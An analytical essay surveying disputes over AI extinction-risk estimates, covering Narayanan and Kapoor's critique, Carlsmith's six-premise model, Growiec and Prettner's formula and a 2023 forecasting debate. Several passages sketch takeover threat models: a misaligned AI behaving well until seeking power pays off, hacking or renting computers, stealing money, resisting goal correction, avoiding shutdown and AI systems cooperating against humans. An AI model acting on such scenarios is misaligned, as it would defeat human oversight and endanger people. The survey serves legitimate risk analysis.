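Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that even a precisely worded forecast of extinction has no sound basis. They republished the paper in October 2026 because they considered the newer estimates no more rigorous. Unlike Guillaume Verdon, they don't think chaos makes such forecasts impossible in principle. They object to governments using the forecasts to limit people's freedom, but not to companies or academics making them. They argue that a government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, should be able to explain why to the people who lose out.

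People usually justify a probability estimate with similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. John Graunt, for example, used London's death records. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

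A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size. They can then use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects the design of an AI system to the chance that people lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record in geopolitics is no reason to trust their forecast of AI extinction. They imagine someone who is excellent at calling elections and who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That person's election record would not make the claim about aliens credible.

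Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument about rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, her habit affects only 1% of her forecasts. It lowers her score on each of those by about 0.01 points under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Averaged over all her forecasts, the loss is about 0.0001 points, while luck moves individual scores thousands of times more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher.

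This overstates the difficulty. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on every event above 1%, so the luck on those events would cancel out. On the same assumptions, about 100,000 questions would then be enough, with only about a thousand on events below 1%. An AI forecaster could answer that many. But skill at predicting a thousand unlikely bankruptcies still wouldn't prove skill at predicting an AI takeover, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger argument.

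Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Scoring may also contribute, because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, such as the tournament's poor record on AI progress, arguing that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

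Harford's criticism is more practical. He argues that people could have an accurate p(doom) and still not know what to guard against. His example is a mainframe computer company whose strategic planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast of demand could have left them unprepared for laptops. Harford also wonders whether people exchange p(doom) figures to avoid serious conversations about AI.

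The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says in the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about how large the risk is.

### What the replies establish

Telling the Future points out that everyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what will happen. Governments therefore rely on forecasts even when they refuse to name a number. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 0.1% as much as the catastrophe itself. On a simple cost-benefit comparison, the rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too speculative is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

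Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. They warn that even a 1% risk would seem to justify stopping AI development when billions of lives are at stake. They are right that enormous losses can make almost any probability look decisive, but 1% is not a tiny chance, and people insure their homes against less likely events.

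Uncertainty about the probability doesn't make the risk small. Someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 0.01%, 1% and 20% has an overall estimate of about 7%. Almost all of that comes from the highest figure, so uncertainty can be a reason for more caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident about what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay, but any defence will need some of the same judgement about AI risk that they distrust in forecasters.

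Low forecasts are no safer as a guide to policy than high ones. A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that optimistic forecasters may be counting on governments to step in. The 2026 panel provides some support for this, since its median expert saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Using the panel's low estimates of catastrophe to argue against such restrictions could be circular, because the estimates may already assume them.

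Other replies are weaker. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning, but he and Narayanan accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, rightly argues that probabilities let people see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful, but the argument doesn't answer their doubts about forecasts of extinction.

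Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a middle position. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but says policymakers can ask experts for more than a single probability. He recommends other ways to express uncertainty, which would make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument discredits any policy that makes sense at a risk of 10% but not at 1%, since nobody can reliably tell the two apart. But many policies don't depend on that distinction. Another of Hanania's readers thinks 2% and 17% call for very similar responses, and a sceptic in the institute's later structured debate called even 0.1–1% "frighteningly high". Supporters of strict rules therefore don't have to defend an exact figure, but they do have to show that the risk isn't far below 0.1%. Agreement among forecasters isn't enough to show this, because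 they may all share the same biases, so the case has to rest on the reasons people give for expecting AI systems to be dangerous or safe.

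## Where the camps' reasoning diverges

Most of those reasons concern one of five claims:

1. Someone builds superintelligence.
2. Alignment fails, so the system pursues goals that its makers didn't intend.
3. The system is able to take control.
4. Nobody stops it in time.
5. The result is an existential catastrophe.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also includes a separate step in which the system seeks power to achieve its goals. A system that had the wrong goals but never sought power could still do harm, though it wouldn't take over.

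The chance that all five claims are true is the product of their probabilities, provided that each probability assumes the earlier claims are true. Five claims at 90% each give 59%, five at 50% give 3%, and five at 10% give 0.001%. Someone who puts each claim at 80% gets 33%, while someone who puts each at 60% gets 8%, although both think every claim is more likely than not.

### Carlsmith's six premises

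Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated a probability for each step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. In May 2023, superforecasters reviewed his report and gave their own estimates.

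| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith's running total | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
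| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But it might be much easier to build one that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, so he put the third premise at only 40%. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People could suffer a disaster that large and still regain control by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing on international bans.

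The superforecasters' answers to the first three premises imply a 42% chance that people can build such systems, want to, and find them hard to align, which is twice Carlsmith's 21%. Yet their overall estimate of catastrophe was 1%, a fifth of his. (Their six answers multiply to 0.2%, because a group's combined answers needn't multiply out as one person's do.) They were less worried than Carlsmith because they doubted that misaligned systems would do so much damage, that the damage would end in disempowerment, and that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

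Carlsmith treated his total as imprecise. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. He gave no new breakdown in the report, but raising only the two premises he had set at 40% to 57% each would have produced that increase.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

A long enough chain of conditional probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's discussion of this problem, the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and lists three ways his own method could mislead.

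People who multiply the probabilities of several steps may fail to update each one on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that we live in a dangerous world, where each of five steps has a 90% chance, and a 50% chance that we live in a safe one, where each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But the correct answer is about 30%, the average of the chance that all five happen in the dangerous world (59%) and in the safe one (0.001%). If the first step happens, we are probably in the dangerous world, so the second step has an 82% chance and the later ones about 90%.

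The number of premises also matters if people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six premises, or 35% from ten. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three premises and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He admitted this check was weak, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A catastrophe could happen even if one of Carlsmith's premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. His 5% estimate is therefore a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for other power-seeking scenarios. The estimate also excludes people who use AI to do harm. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post about his report, warned that such narrow categories can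 give readers a false sense of security unless they also see an estimate of the wider risk.

Carlsmith replies that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. That is a good reason to keep the steps, but it doesn't show that the probability he gets by multiplying them is accurate. The same arithmetic can also make survival look less likely. If humanity needs five things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of disaster is 41%. The steps are more useful for finding out where two people disagree than for calculating an overall probability.

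### Growiec and Prettner's two routes to doom

Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities, each of which assumes the earlier events in its route:

- **p1:** AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- **p2:** AI takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere.
- **p3:** The AI's goals conflict with long-run human flourishing.
- **p4:** An AI that starts with good goals can't correct them when they turn out to be flawed.

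Their formula is

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

The first product is the chance of doom from an AI that is misaligned from the start. The second covers an AI that starts out aligned but later causes a disaster, perhaps because its actions have unforeseen side effects and it resists changes to its goals. If all four probabilities are 50%, the two routes add 12.5% and 6.25%, about 19% in total.

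In this model, AI can take over without a coup. Companies might hand decisions to AI one at a time because competitors that have already done so are faster and cheaper. Growiec and Prettner therefore count some takeovers that people choose, and even some that turn out very well.

They chose values that roughly reproduce the published figures of well-known people:

| Person matched | p1: AI arrives | p2: takeover | p3: misaligned | p4: can't be corrected | p(doom) |
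|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 95% | 100% | 100% | — | 95% |
| Hinton | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Bengio | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Amodei | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Musk | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| LeCun | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

These values are only illustrations, and Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. The rows for Amodei and Musk have similar totals but reflect very different expectations. In the Amodei row, people usually stay in charge, while in the Musk row, AI usually takes over but is very likely to have good goals.

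Some of the matches are poor. Yudkowsky's figure already assumes that someone builds superintelligence, so a calculation of it shouldn't include the chance that AI arrives. Bengio and Amodei both count deliberate misuse, which the model leaves out. People's own arguments are better evidence than these matches of which steps they doubt.

### Which steps people reject

LeCun rejects language models as a path to superintelligence but thinks a different design could reach human-level AI, so he disagrees with Hinton and Bengio mainly about whether such AI can be controlled. Growiec and Prettner's illustration fits this, since it gives the technology a 50% chance of arriving but puts total P(doom) at only 0.01%.

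The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In an open letter to Pinker, Alexander answers the claim that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless by pointing out that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though size has several dimensions. He thinks AI will similarly become better than people even at the things it does relatively badly, and he sees no good reason to expect progress to stop just before human level. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, but it bears more on how fast a superintelligent system could gain power than on whether anyone can build one.

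Andreessen rejects the second step of the argument. He claims AI has no goals, so it can't have the wrong ones. Many of the researchers in Field's "controllable tool" cluster reason similarly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both take superintelligence seriously but disagree about how often alignment would fail and what would happen if it did. Christiano thinks people's efforts can make a large difference, while Yudkowsky expects current methods to fail almost every time.

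They disagree partly about whether people can learn from smaller failures. Carlsmith expected weaker systems to misbehave first and give people a chance to respond, which would make later failures less likely. But he also warned, much as Karnofsky does, that a misaligned system might behave well long after its release, until seeking power was worth the risk. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what follows a takeover, since only Christiano thinks most people might survive it.

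Richard Sutton disagrees with both of them at the last step, because he thinks people should welcome succession by AI. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disagreements between "doomers" and "boomers" by whether they concern definitional, factual, causal or moral premises. Sutton's disagreement is largely moral, and no experiment could settle it. LeCun's is mostly causal, so evidence about how AI systems behave should be able to change his mind or his opponents'.

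### Narayanan's market argument

Some accelerationists share the doomers' forecast of what AI will be able to do but disagree with them mainly about control. Vitalik Buterin, for example, puts his hope in better defences. The borderline accelerationist Prakash Narayanan expects self-improving AI within a year but rules out the death of all humans by 2050.

In his interview with Shapira, he describes AI as a multiplayer game in which no single system can take control of the future. He compares the doomers' scenario to a perpetual motion machine because he thinks it ignores the money and time needed to build data centres. He doesn't fully accept their forecast because he expects self-improvement to be less powerful than they do.

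Carlsmith's account of how an AI system might gain power partly supports him. Factories and laboratories take time to build, and people would probably notice them. But a system could hack or rent existing computers, and it could raise money by stealing or by selling useful services. If it earned enough, it could pay for its own data centres, in which case the market would be helping it to gain power.

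Rivalry among AI systems is also less reassuring than Narayanan suggests. Growiec and Prettner argue that software is so easy to copy that small advantages could compound until one system dominated the rest. Narayanan can reply that copies need hardware, which is scarce and has owners. Even if he is right, a balance of power among AI systems needn't protect people. In the late nineteenth century, rivalry stopped any one European country from ruling all of Africa, but together European countries still took most of the continent. Carlsmith points out that AI systems with fairly different goals could cooperate against humans.

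Competition could also make people give up control faster, since a company that insisted on having people make decisions might lose to one that didn't. Narayanan's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that one AI will suddenly take over the world, but a much weaker reason to think that people will stay in charge, and it can't justify a P(doom) of zero.

### When sceptics and worriers argued for eight weeks

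*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a structured debate that the Forecasting Research Institute held in April and May 2023 to try to find out which disagreements mattered most. The debate was between 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

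The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants also looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes many AI takeovers with survivors.

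| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to the growing response from governments and the public. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began.

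The short-term questions explained little of the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The 5% is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is, so an unlikely answer could narrow the gap by much more.

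The groups agreed about the first step. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. They disagreed about four other things:

- how long AI would take to far surpass people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
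- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society would respond

Timing seems to account for a lot of the disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% and 30%. The broader definition of a bad outcome, which included a halving of the population or very low well-being, helped to narrow the gap. But when the organisers kept the 2100 deadline and asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity, the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

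The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond to a long debate. But the participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, which suggests that misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

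The two groups also disagreed about whether arguments with many steps, like Carlsmith's, are a good way to predict the future. The sceptics mostly doubted that they are, so a more careful estimate of any one step would be unlikely to persuade them. They said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds.
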